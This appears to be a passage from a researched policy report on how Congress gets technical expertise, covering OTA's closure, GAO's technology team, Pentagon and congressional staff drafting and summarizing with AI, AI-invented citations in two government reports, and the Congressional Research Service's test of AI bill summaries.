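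Republicans had long suspected bias as well. Critics in the 1970s said Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office, and Senator Jesse Helms accused it in 1988 of being obsessed with discrediting Reagan's missile program. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's working life, so a board split evenly between the parties could not fully reassure Republicans. But even Warner judged OTA's quality control as careful as GAO's and CBO's. Rush Holt, a physicist and former House member, said in 2016 that OTA had simply seen that the missile technology would not work as claimed.

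House and Senate negotiators agreed on July 27, 1995, to disband the Office of Technology Assessment, according to Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. Houghton thanked the staff on the House's behalf in *In Memoriam* (1995), the day before the office closed on September 29.

Nobody measured how well Congress oversaw agencies with OTA and without it. OTA closed amid the other upheavals of 1995, so no one can attribute a later failure of oversight to its loss alone. Evidence of its influence is also thin. According to a 1995 commentary in The Scientist, *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, its reports only occasionally had a clear, identifiable effect. A report can improve the questions at a hearing without visibly affecting a law, but no one counted those questions.

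### GAO takes up the work

Congress at first relied more on the National Academies, whose expert panels usually recommend a course of action, but its use of them soon fell back to its earlier level. In 2001 Congress set aside up to $500,000 of GAO's money for a trial technology assessment. GAO chose to study fingerprint, face and similar identification systems for border control. It consulted 35 outside experts and published the assessment in November 2002.

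GAO's technology assessment work grew slowly, with 16 assessments published between 2002 and April 2020. Congress never passed a specific law for this work, relying on instructions in the committee reports that accompany spending bills. In 2004, the House rejected a proposal to add $30 million for a technology assessment center.

In 2019, at Congress's urging, GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected that the team would have 175 staff in 2025, up from 49 in 2019. By February 2025, the team had published 32 assessments and 53 two-page briefs on new technologies.

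| | OTA | GAO's technology team |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 143 permanent posts (1995) | 175 projected (2025) |
| Full assessments | 15 to 20 a year (early 1980s) | 6 (2024) |
| Choice of subjects | Bipartisan board of 12 legislators | GAO, from requests and on its own initiative |
| Other work | Background papers, briefings, testimony | Audits of federal science programs, consultations, short briefs |

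The team is larger than OTA was but produces fewer assessments, partly because it also audits agencies. That makes it less of a replacement for OTA but arguably more useful for oversight, since people who understand a technology work alongside auditors who examine the agencies using it. Critics doubted that an agency built around audits could take on OTA's broader questions, and one group complained that its reports contained few policy options. Some recent assessments have included more, such as one on regenerative medicine that offered 11.

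### Attempts to bring OTA back

The 1972 law is still in force, so Congress could revive OTA with little more than an appropriation and a new board. The House voted $6 million for this in its fiscal 2020 bill, but the final law included no money for it. One precedent for a small restart is the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on agency procedure. Congress defunded it in 1995 and revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

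The most careful recent study did not consider reviving OTA, because Congress had spent years building up GAO instead. Congress ordered the study in 2018 from the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments. The 2019 report found that Congress needed more scientific expertise while most indicators of its capacity were getting worse. It recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and creating an adviser's office to help committees hire scientists. A member of the study panel, Michael McCord, told a House hearing that he did not think reviving OTA would be a terrible idea, but he doubted that Congress would sustain an office it had declined to fund for 25 years. GAO says it has since substantially closed the gaps the academy identified, though this is its own assessment.

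AI has renewed calls to revive OTA. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026), Kosar calls GAO's team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. His former coauthor Zach Graves thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million a year. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues that without OTA lawmakers depend too much on the technology industry. Six of its largest companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Moran calls the old office nonideological and a resounding success. Many conservatives disagree, and the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* acknowledges their lingering doubts about its political baggage.

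The 2026 proposals are mainly about helping Congress write laws for AI companies. An office that also checked agencies would need engineers who could read a weapons program's test data, and would have to get that data from departments that may refuse, as the CIA did.

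## Agencies that write their reports to Congress with AI

The Pentagon encourages its staff to write reports to Congress with an LLM. Two senior defense officials described the practice publicly in 2026, and their remarks are the most direct evidence that agencies write reports this way. Evidence of errors comes from other sources. A White House commission and an Australian government department both published reports with invented references in 2025, and GAO has found gaps in several agencies' records of their own AI use.

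### The rollout of GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff and contractors access to commercial LLMs. The platform started with a government version of Google's Gemini. The department added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026).

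Use grew quickly, but officials' figures conflict. On June 12, 2026, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that 80,000 people in the department had used AI in December and that 1.5 million now used it "every day", according to the transcript in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). In September his deputy, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had ever used GenAI.mil and that about half a million used it nearly every day. Michael was probably counting everyone who had ever tried it. The same week as Mazol's statement, the Pentagon's top AI officer said the platform had had more than two million users in a single week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). Nobody has explained why this exceeds Mazol's total. None of these figures shows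 how many people use the platform to write to Congress.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, praised defense officials for cutting through organizational inertia and called the momentum of the office that runs GenAI.mil "undeniable" by measures of speed and scale (CNAS, 2026). Training and supervision have grown more slowly. Michael said 50,000 people had signed up for an hour of training with Google, one for every 30 users he claimed. GAO found that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

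### Two accounts of AI-drafted reports

Michael gave congressional reports as one example of what employees had found to do with the platform. Speaking as if he were one of them, he described loading "all the papers" into the system and getting a draft of an annual report to Congress in five hours. The report would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time.

His interviewer, Dan Patt, then asked about hallucinations, and whether employees stay engaged if they hand their work to a model. Michael pointed to the training, the written policies and "appropriate guardrails", and said the same rules applied as for a web browser. He did not describe a step where a person checks a draft against its sources. The browser comparison is weak here because a browser displays a page that someone else wrote, while a model can make up facts, such as a flight test that never happened.

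The other account is slightly older and describes one actual report. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary who works under Michael, told a technology conference in April about a team that owed Congress a report but had fewer people than usual. Glassman did not want to tell Congress there would be no report, so he told the team to use GenAI.mil and "do the best you can". About a week later the team told him the result was "the best report we've written in the past five years", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026).

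The team was short of people because of cuts to the Pentagon's civilian workforce. The Pentagon eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, about 10 percent of the total, without a plan to review the effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Glassman said that the department had lost "some really, really good people" and that staff were under pressure to use the AI tools.

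Glassman's story is reasonable evidence that a Pentagon team drafted a report to Congress with an LLM and was pleased with it, but poor evidence that the report was good. The people who called it the best in five years had just written it, and Glassman, who repeated their verdict, had told them to use the tool. He did not explain what was better about it. A report can be clearer and better organized than last year's and still give a missile delivery date that is fourteen months too early. He also told DefenseScoop that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the efficiency gains.

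Neither official named a report, so outsiders cannot compare an AI-drafted report with the previous edition or ask the committee that received it whether it was useful. Nobody has said publicly who reviewed these drafts, how long the review took, or whether Michael's five hours include it. It is also unclear whether the department told Congress that it had used AI to draft them. Both officials were speaking to outside audiences, and the Pentagon did not respond to Fortune's request for comment for Rogelberg's article. TechRadar's *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can* reports that the department expects staff to review AI output before submitting it, but gives no detail. The article also attributes Glassman's words to Michael, so it is not a strong source for what the rules require.

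### The case for drafting with AI

According to TechRadar's summary, Michael argues that mandated reports are repetitive, take a lot of work and have only a handful of readers, so AI can free employees for more valuable tasks. Much of this is plausible. An annual report answers the same questions each year, and its account of a program's purpose and legal basis may barely change. An LLM can update last year's edition. It can also go through more of the program's files than a short-staffed team has time to read, which might make the report more complete.

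An agency that doesn't use AI may also produce something worse than a careful human draft. Without AI, Glassman's team might not have produced a report at all. A committee preparing for a budget hearing in March can do more with an imperfect report in February than with a better one in June. People also copy outdated paragraphs and mistype figures when they write reports without AI.

If each of the 1,429 reporting requirements GAO counted for fiscal 2020 took 200 hours to meet, and AI cut that to five, the saving would be about 279,000 hours, or 134 staff-years at 2,080 working hours a year. This rough estimate is almost certainly too high, because it applies one official's example to every requirement, including brief notices that never took 200 hours. Even so, 134 staff-years is less than 0.2 percent of the 78,000 positions the department eliminated.

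How much time an office saves by drafting with AI depends on how long it spends checking the draft. If the forty-page missile report contained 400 factual statements, a reviewer who spent the whole five hours checking them would have 45 seconds for each, which is not long enough to find the right test log. At five minutes each, the check would take about 33 hours, and the report would still take 162 fewer hours than before. These numbers are invented, but on any similar assumptions an office could check its AI drafts properly and keep most of the time it saved.

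A small readership is a reason to put less work into a report, but it also means fewer people might notice a mistake. If almost nobody reads a report, Congress could repeal the requirement, which an agency cannot do on its own. Repeal would save all 200 hours and avoid the risk of a false statement in the official record.

### Invented references in two government reports

In May 2025 a commission that President Trump had set up under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. Reporters at the news site NOTUS tried to trace its more than 500 references and found that seven of the cited works did not seem to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as the first author of a paper on adolescent anxiety, told them that she had not written it.

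Some of the real references were also wrong. The commission cited a review by the statistician Joanne McKenzie and her colleagues as evidence on talk therapy, but McKenzie told the reporters that the review had not covered talk therapy. A checker could not have found this error by looking up the title, and would have had to open the paper or ask one of its authors.

The Washington Post then found that some of the report's web links contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to its citations, which is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT or a similar tool for at least part of the research. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and posted a corrected version, and the health department said the substance had not changed.

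In the Australian case, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to review a computer system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations, and published the review in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies health and welfare law, noticed that the review cited a nonexistent book, attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, on a subject outside her field. He found about 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, and alerted the press.

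In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It agreed to refund the last installment of its fee. The department said the recommendations stood. Rudge was not reassured, because Deloitte had replaced some of the fake references with several real ones each. He took this as a sign that the original claims were not based on any particular source.

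Neither document was a mandated report to Congress, but both had gone through an official process before publication. In both cases, that process missed references that a person could have disproved in a few minutes with a library catalog. Outsiders found the errors after publication because the references were public and, in Rudge's case, because he happened to know the supposed author.

Outsiders have few such ways to check a mandated report on a missile. Its sources are test logs, schedules and contractor data, which they usually cannot get, so an invented flight test would look to them like a real one.

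### Why a few cases do not give an error rate

The number of scandals doesn't show how reliable AI-drafted reports are, because it depends on how many reports agencies write with AI, what share of those contain a serious error, and what share of the errors somebody discovers, all of which are unknown. Suppose agencies send Congress 1,000 AI-drafted reports in a year and newspapers report two embarrassing errors. If outsiders discover half of all serious errors, about four reports had one. If they discover one in fifty, about a hundred did.

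The success stories have the opposite bias. Officials promoting a tool choose the examples and have no reason to mention a draft that a team threw away. Glassman said he could not recall regretting using GenAI.mil once in five months, but a user who does not check the output may never find out that it was wrong.

Error rates for a single document are more reliable but don't generalize well. In one report, seven of more than 500 references were to nonexistent works, a little over 1 percent. That rate can't be applied to reports written with other models, drafted from source documents the writers supplied, or checked afterward. Deloitte's model dates from 2024, and newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes. To measure how often AI-drafted reports are wrong, someone would have to take a random sample and compare the claims with the underlying record. No agency has published such a study of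 its reports to Congress.

### What agencies know about their own AI use

Drawing that sample would require a list of the reports that agencies drafted with AI. Federal law already requires agencies to keep a related annual inventory of their AI "use cases", meaning the purposes for which they use AI. GAO audits have repeatedly found these inventories incomplete.

GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories of AI uses for fiscal 2022. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. It released its first in March 2026, listing seven uses, all in early development. GAO warned that failing to report AI uses hinders oversight by Congress and the public. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 1,110 uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571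 a year earlier. Uses involving generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282.

The most detailed audit covers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The agency's AI inventory listed 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 62 entries had at least one quality problem. More than a quarter of the entries gave no expected benefit, and nearly a tenth left out whether the project was active or what stage it had reached. The IRS added one tool, which looks for possible insider threats, to the inventory more than two and a half years after work on it began.

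Because the inventory could not show which uses were missing, GAO also read other documents and interviewed officials. It found that the criminal investigation unit had several AI tools for gathering online information to build cases, none of which were in the inventory. It also found that IRS officials had not known that ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, was using AI.

The errors occurred because instructions did not make clear that contractors' tools counted, and because the IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff from the team that ran them. Officials also said they preferred a partial entry to none. GAO did not trace any of the errors to an LLM. Official information could be unreliable before agencies began drafting it with AI, and staff cuts can remove the people who check it. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations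 and updated its policy in February 2026 to explain how the rules apply to contractors' tools and law enforcement tools.

Even a perfect inventory of AI uses would not show which reports to Congress an LLM had drafted. Each entry describes a tool or a purpose, so one entry for an office chatbot could cover thousands of documents. Agencies may also leave some common commercial products out of the public version. The White House budget office's guidance exempts the Defense Department, which has the best-known AI-drafted reports, from listing its individual uses.

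### Rules on disclosing AI drafting

No federal law or rule appears to require an agency to tell Congress that AI drafted a report, and no committee is publicly known to have demanded a list of such reports since Michael and Glassman spoke. A committee could ask for such a list without a new law, as it asks for many other things in the documents that accompany spending bills. The official who signs the cover letter is still responsible for the report's contents, even if AI drafted them.

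The closest measure in 2026 is a bill about a single agency. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act of 2026* (2026), which the House has passed, would require the SBA to report on its use of AI and machine learning. The SBA published no inventory for four years. The bill would add another mandated report to those Congress already receives.

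## Congressional offices that read and draft with AI

Congressional aides were using ChatGPT to summarize agency reports by the spring of 2025, about a year before Pentagon officials described drafting such reports with AI. The House and Senate have since approved several chatbots for official work, with loose rules and no known enforcement. Most evidence about how staff use them comes from interviews, many anonymous.

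### How the two chambers approved the tools

The House started with 40 ChatGPT Plus licenses, which its digital services team gave to interested offices in April 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. *Unleashing Efficiency*, a guide from the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, includes the team's early instructions, in which it told offices not to share draft bills, speeches or other internal documents with AI tools. POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit staffed mostly by former congressional aides, trains congressional offices to use AI.

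In 2024 the Committee on House Administration held a private meeting with House officers, outside AI experts and about 150 chiefs of staff. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, published in August 2026, traces Congress's first AI guidance to that meeting, though the digital services team's instructions are probably older. The House adopted a formal policy in September 2024. Its rules for the Congress that began in January 2025 called for AI tools "to support effective oversight" by drafting, analyzing and comparing legislative texts, according to POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules*, but those tasks don't involve reading agency reports.

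In the summer of 2025 the House bought 6,000 licenses for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which works inside the chamber's existing office software. Offices could sign up starting in January 2026. By August about half the licenses were in use, and House officials had extended the deal. That share doesn't capture all AI use by staff, because some offices pay for other products. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant* found payments for ChatGPT Pro by 19 member offices in one House spending statement.

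The Senate followed in March 2026. According to FedScoop, a notice from the Senate sergeant at arms approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and offered every employee a free license for either ChatGPT or Gemini. By June, the House had approved those three and Anthropic's Claude, Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation said in an interview with Tews (2026), *Can Congress Use AI?*. The Senate had not approved Claude.

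Senate offices also lack the most capable systems. McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in September, in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools*, that Senate offices may use chatbots but none of the more advanced tools at the center of the debate over AI safety. Those probably include agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with many steps. A chatbot answers questions about the documents an aide gives it, while an agent could go through ten years of missile reports and GAO audits and list every change in the delivery date. Pentagon staff had built about 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by the spring, according to DefenseScoop.

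In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) told House appropriators that approval reviews of more than a year were not uncommon and that some requests never received a formal answer. POPVOX Foundation had a direct interest in these reviews. According to Wilson (2025) in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, a member's office submitted the foundation's own chatbot for new aides in February 2025, and the House had neither approved nor rejected it by December.

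### The rules and their enforcement

Under the House's 2024 policy, staff may generally use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information or major decisions, but they need a manager's approval to use it for letters to constituents or a member's talking points. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* describes these rules based on POPVOX Foundation's review of the policy. Current House guidance forbids giving a chatbot sensitive material, such as constituents' information, and using AI to make deepfakes, make personnel decisions or finalize legislation, according to the Post, which obtained internal policies from both chambers.

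An aide who asks a chatbot to summarize an unclassified missile report for personal use would be within these rules. If a subcommittee then set the program's funding based on that summary, the limit on major decisions might apply, but it is unclear when relying on a summary counts as using AI to make a decision. Most of the limits protect private information or govern what an office publishes. None of the reported limits requires an aide to open the report or check the summary against it.

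A staffer who breaks the rules can lose access to AI tools, be suspended or fired, or face a fine or prison. The Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, and nobody it asked knew of a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined anyone. There could be confidential cases, and the House office responsible would not comment on enforcement. Catching violations depends largely on staff reporting themselves or their colleagues, but most of those interviewed did not know the rules. One former senior Republican aide said his office subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude and "just had a free-for-all".

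A House office that wants Copilot is supposed to have its own written AI policy, but it isn't clear how many do. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has gone further than the Senate requires. Her staff must take AI training, may not use AI to generate final products such as floor speeches, and face unannounced spot checks.

### An amendment summary with the chatbot's reply left in

In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defense bill with a short summary. In the public record, the summary began with a meaningless fragment, a timestamp, and the words "Claude responded". A staffer had pasted in the chatbot's answer along with the text around it.

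"Not a shocker," Luna wrote. "Most staff use it." She said she had not used AI to write the amendment itself and had told her staff to double-check. The summary did not break any House rule.

Anyone who read the first line before filing could have caught this mistake, so the office evidently did not proofread the summary carefully. A fluent summary that misdescribed the amendment would have been harder to notice and would probably never have circulated on social media. Luna's staff also knew what their own amendment was meant to do, whereas an aide summarizing an agency's report starts with much less knowledge of the subject.

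### Uses that bear on oversight

The clearest account of an aide using AI to read agency reports comes from a Senate committee staffer who spoke to the Washington Examiner in spring 2025. The staffer used ChatGPT on 40- and 50-page reports from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on both. "I use AI to get a summary," the staffer said. "If something jumps out, I go to the full report."

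This is a sensible way to sort a large pile of documents, and the aide sometimes opened the originals. But the aide would read a full report only when its summary already included something worrying.

Staff also use AI to prepare for hearings. Wilson told the Examiner that some aides use it to pull the main points from witnesses' written testimony. A Republican aide told the Post that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. Bad suggestions are fairly easy to catch, because an aide can look up a proposed witness, and a witness can correct a question that rests on a false premise. The greater risk is that the questions will be too narrow, because a model given only the agency's report is unlikely to suggest asking about a failed test that the report omits.

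Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, has the bill analysis tool that Steil praised for costing less than a dollar a run. The tool also drafts a regulatory impact statement, according to the Committee on House Administration. Unlike a bill summary, an impact statement predicts effects, so checking it takes outside evidence. Florman, a House staffer, built a similar tool, The Capitol Wire, which adds a verification section with page numbers to each summary. He told Roll Call that AI "is not always accurate" and should not replace staff (*Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing*, 2026).

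| Use | What could expose an error |
|---|---|
| Summary of an agency report | The report, if the error is in the summary; the agency's files, if it is in the report |
| Summary of written testimony | The testimony, or the witness at the hearing |
| Suggested witnesses | A search or a phone call |
| Hearing questions | The witness's answer |
| Summary of a bill | The bill |
| Predicted effects of a bill | Outside data and experts |

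Nobody has measured how common these uses are. Colin Raby, a former AI specialist in one House office, estimated in 2025 that two-thirds of the staffers he had worked with used ChatGPT daily. A year later, Wilson was still meeting staffers who had never written a prompt. Neither saw a representative group, since an office that hires an AI specialist is probably more enthusiastic about AI than most, and offices that ask for training may be less confident with it. Some members have banned AI from their offices.

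### The case that AI restores capacity

Advocates argue that Congress needs AI to keep up with the executive branch. Wilson told the Examiner that without it, Congress would be using "a calculator to double-check the work of a supercomputer". People familiar with House operations gave the Post a similar reason for the rapid adoption, saying Congress cannot oversee an executive branch that uses AI everywhere if it does not keep up. Steil adds that staff can build AI tools cheaply.

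The comparison with a supercomputer holds for volume. Given only this year's missile report and the last five, an LLM can find a contradiction between a table and the text, or a delivery date that slipped without explanation. A committee with no time to read the reports would miss both. But the committee usually does not have the test logs, so it cannot check the reports the way someone with the inputs can double-check a calculation.

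In *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) expect AI to help legislators write more intricate laws and so exert more control over the executive. Detailed laws leave agencies less room for interpretation, but Congress would still have to check whether agencies followed them.

Noveck proposes using AI to bring in information from outside the agencies. Committees would invite the public to suggest questions for witnesses and submit evidence, and AI would remove duplicates, group the rest by theme and flag submissions from people with relevant experience. Brazil's Senate has taken public questions for hearings since 2015 and has begun using AI to sort them. It received 46,000 questions for 546 hearings in 2023 (about 84 per hearing) and 69,000 for 440 hearings in 2024 (about 157 per hearing). According to Noveck, senators responded to roughly 90 percent of the questions.

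Those figures don't include how many questions uncovered a problem. Still, Noveck's proposal could help Congress check reports as well as read them, because a contractor's engineer or a soldier at a test range may know that the missile is late. This would be fire-alarm oversight, in which people outside Congress alert it to problems, with AI sorting the alerts. POPVOX Foundation and four partner groups are trying something similar with former federal employees, who record what they learned about how laws and regulations work in practice. An open-source AI tool groups their accounts for Congress.

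Wilson also argues that demanding perfect accuracy prevents useful work. The acting Librarian of Congress told appropriators in March 2026 that CRS could not accept a single hallucination or bad citation, but Wilson says no AI system can meet that standard. CRS has a backlog of thousands of bills without summaries. Her argument is strongest for documents that nobody would otherwise read, where even an imperfect summary may help. It is weaker for anything published under CRS's name, because not having to check CRS's work is part of why staff trust it. In CRS's own test, fewer than 3 percent of about 3,000 AI-written bill summaries met its standards, according to Legis1.

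### What worries members and staff

Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, told the Post, "We want to make sure we're using AI, and AI isn't using us." Representative Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the Committee on House Administration, said that AI should free CRS's analysts for work only they can do and "should never, ever replace them," FedScoop reported. Staff mention more practical problems, including tools that invent bills and confusion about which uses the rules allow.

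Competition between offices makes it harder for them to limit AI use. A Republican press secretary whose office limits AI complained to the Post that other offices have an unfair advantage, and said her own could "churn out so many op-eds" if it were less strict. She had also caught her assistant breaking the office's policy. The same pressure could affect oversight, since a committee that checks every AI summary will get through fewer reports than one that does not.

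The Post also raises a conflict of interest, since lawmakers are relying on products from companies they are responsible for regulating. Its reporters found no case of a chatbot slanting an answer to favor its maker.

### The lawyers who correct AI-written bills

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel, a small office that turns members' ideas into legal text, requested $18.4 million for fiscal 2026 (Burke 2025, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). Its lawyers now reportedly spend more time fixing AI-drafted bills than writing them from scratch would take.

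The complaint comes from an article by Owen Dahlkamp in Politico on August 17, 2026, and other outlets have repeated it. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* explains that Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who work or have worked with the office. The comparison came from an anonymous person who had advised the office on technology, so it is a secondhand estimate, not a measurement. Burke, who heads the office, was more cautious in March testimony. He expected AI to add to the workload in the near term and said that text from outsiders, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise.

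Requests to the office rose 5.7 percent over the first 13 months of this Congress compared with the same period of the last one, from 21,979 to 23,239. The 72 percent rise that Politico cited covers only the first 60 days. The office has hired many new lawyers, and its attorneys' average experience has fallen 22 percent since the Congress of 2019 to 2021, which could slow the work whatever tools the drafters use.

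The reported errors are still plausible. According to a former head of the office, AI struggles to tell whether a bill needs a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A bill that defines "state" as the 50 states can shut Washington, D.C., and tribal nations out of a program. Spotting such mistakes takes a specialist, and drafting with AI shifts that work from the person who writes the bill to the person who reviews it.

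The House's Comparative Print Suite, an older tool, avoids part of this problem. It shows how a bill would change existing law, and when it cannot place a change with confidence, it returns an error so that a person can resolve the question. A chatbot may instead produce an answer that looks as finished as the rest of its output.

Congress has an office of lawyers to review bills but no equivalent for agency reports, so nobody there is in a position to complain that AI-drafted reports take longer to correct.

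### Two other legislatures

Estonia's parliament began developing two AI search assistants for members and staff in late 2023. The assistants answer questions in Estonian and English from the official gazette of laws and the parliament's legislative database. A witness told the House in December 2025 that limiting a model to a fixed set of documents is one way to reduce made-up answers (Committee on House Administration, *Top Takeaways from Subcommittee Hearing on Future of Constituent Engagement*, 2025). This works well for laws, because the text is the authority on what the law is, but an agency report can be wrong about the events it describes.

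South Dakota's legislature is closer to a Congress with AI and hardly any staff. Its legislators have no full-time aides, and State Senator Amber Hulse told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation.

### Whether anyone has documented a full loop

No one has publicly identified a report that AI both wrote and read with no person checking it. The idea that this happens is an inference from separate accounts. Pentagon officials have described teams drafting reports to Congress with AI, and congressional aides have described reading agency reports through AI summaries. The best-documented examples of the two practices involve different agencies and are about a year apart.

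The Pentagon officials did not explain what review their drafts received, and the Senate staffer opened some reports in full. To prove that a loop had occurred, someone would have to name a report, show that agency staff never checked the draft against their files, and show that the committee relied on an AI summary. Neither agencies nor committees publish records of those steps. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that either chamber had voted on.

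Even if careless use of AI is uncommon, some reports could be drafted by AI without checking and then read only through an AI summary. Suppose the Pentagon sent an unchecked AI draft for one in ten of the 1,429 reporting requirements GAO counted for fiscal 2020, and committees read one in ten of its reports only through an AI summary. If the two were unrelated, about 14 reports a year would fall into both groups. These rates are hypothetical, and the real overlap could be larger, because a routine report that seems hardly worth writing by hand probably also seems hardly worth reading in full. Many such reports may have gone unread before AI, so even an unchecked summary of them increases how much committees can read.

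Outsiders could look for errors in published reports, but most mandated reports have not reached the public collection. First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By* describes a project that compared the House Clerk's list of nearly 3,300 mandated reports with the Government Publishing Office's holdings. The office had received about 1,060 of them, less than a third, though the law exempts some of the others.

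## Tests of AI summaries of official documents

CRS spent two years testing whether LLMs could summarize bills, and fewer than 3 percent of the summaries met its standards. Its director, Karen Donfried, reported the result to the Committee on House Administration on June 25, 2026. CRS tried six models on about 1,000 bills and judged the summaries on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Legis1, a political news and data service, puts the number of summaries at 3,000, which means fewer than 90 passed. In 2026, researchers also found that LLM summaries of court cases and hospital records often left out important points.

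### Why CRS ran the test

CRS writes the bill summaries for Congress.gov, the official legislative website, and it cannot keep up. By May 2026 members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in this Congress, and CRS had 12 people to summarize them, according to FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform*. CRS wrote 5,407 bill summaries in fiscal 2025, according to the Library of Congress's budget request, which FedScoop posted. For a staff of 12, that is roughly nine summaries per person per week.

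In 2024 Robert Newlen, then interim director of CRS, told a House panel that CRS was looking at five AI models for bill summaries and hoped to use them soon. CRS had also reviewed some of the AI-written bill summaries that Politico was offering its subscribers, and Newlen said they "did not pass the test", according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*. In *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, Newlen (2026), by then acting Librarian of Congress, told House appropriators that bill summaries were still the top priority among the Library's AI experiments. He said that the Library had been limited to existing public models, and he wanted one trained on legislative data.

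### What the 3 percent figure measures

Representative Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, took the result as a warning against "a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy. The figure supports the narrower conclusion that CRS could not have published these models' summaries without people correcting them. It does not mean that 97 percent contained a false statement, because a summary had to meet four CRS standards at once. An accurate summary written in slanted language would fail, as would one that invented a provision. If a summary had an independent 40 percent chance of meeting each standard, only 2.6 percent would meet all four.

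The figure also combines results from six models and two years. The oldest models probably date from about 2024, and LLMs have improved a great deal since then. CRS evidently did not run every model on every bill, since 3,000 summaries of 1,000 bills is three per bill. If each model wrote 500 summaries and all 90 that passed came from the newest model, that model passed 18 percent of the time, which is still poor but suggests rapid progress. If the 90 were spread evenly across the models, the results would show no progress.

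Press accounts of the hearing don't include a pass rate for first drafts written by people. CRS reviews its analysts' work before publication, and some of their drafts surely need changes too. It is also unclear how long the failed AI drafts would have taken to fix. An analyst might fix a clumsy sentence in a minute but would have to read the bill to find a missing provision.

CRS also had an interest in how members understood the result, because chatbots compete with its analysts for congressional staff's attention and Donfried was asking for money to hire AI specialists and obtain a better model. According to excerpts published by the Committee on House Administration, she told Representative Laurel Lee that she was not confident AI could produce accurate analysis and would prefer that offices come to CRS first, which is reasonable advice, though it also favors CRS.

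Bills may be harder to summarize than agency reports. Many bills consist of instructions to strike or insert words in existing laws, so a writer has to know those laws to explain what the bill does. An agency report is mostly ordinary prose about events. LLMs may therefore do better on the missile report than on a tax bill, but the CRS test can't show whether they do.

### The evaluation planned for fiscal 2027

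CRS and the Library's technology office plan to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Legis1 describes a 12-month evaluation, so full results are unlikely before the fall of 2027. By then the companies will probably have replaced some of the models behind these products, so a pass rate for "ChatGPT" will be of little use unless CRS records which version it tested.

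CRS would learn more from this round if it gave every product the same bills and included first drafts by its own analysts, without telling the graders which were which. It could also time how long an analyst took to bring each draft up to standard, since a tool whose drafts all fail could still be useful if each takes only five minutes to correct.

CRS is trying AI on smaller jobs. Donfried said her staff had broken writing a bill summary into steps, one of which is identifying bills headed for a floor vote so that analysts can summarize those first. She thought an AI tool could be very helpful with that step. A mistake there might delay a summary but would not put anything false in it.

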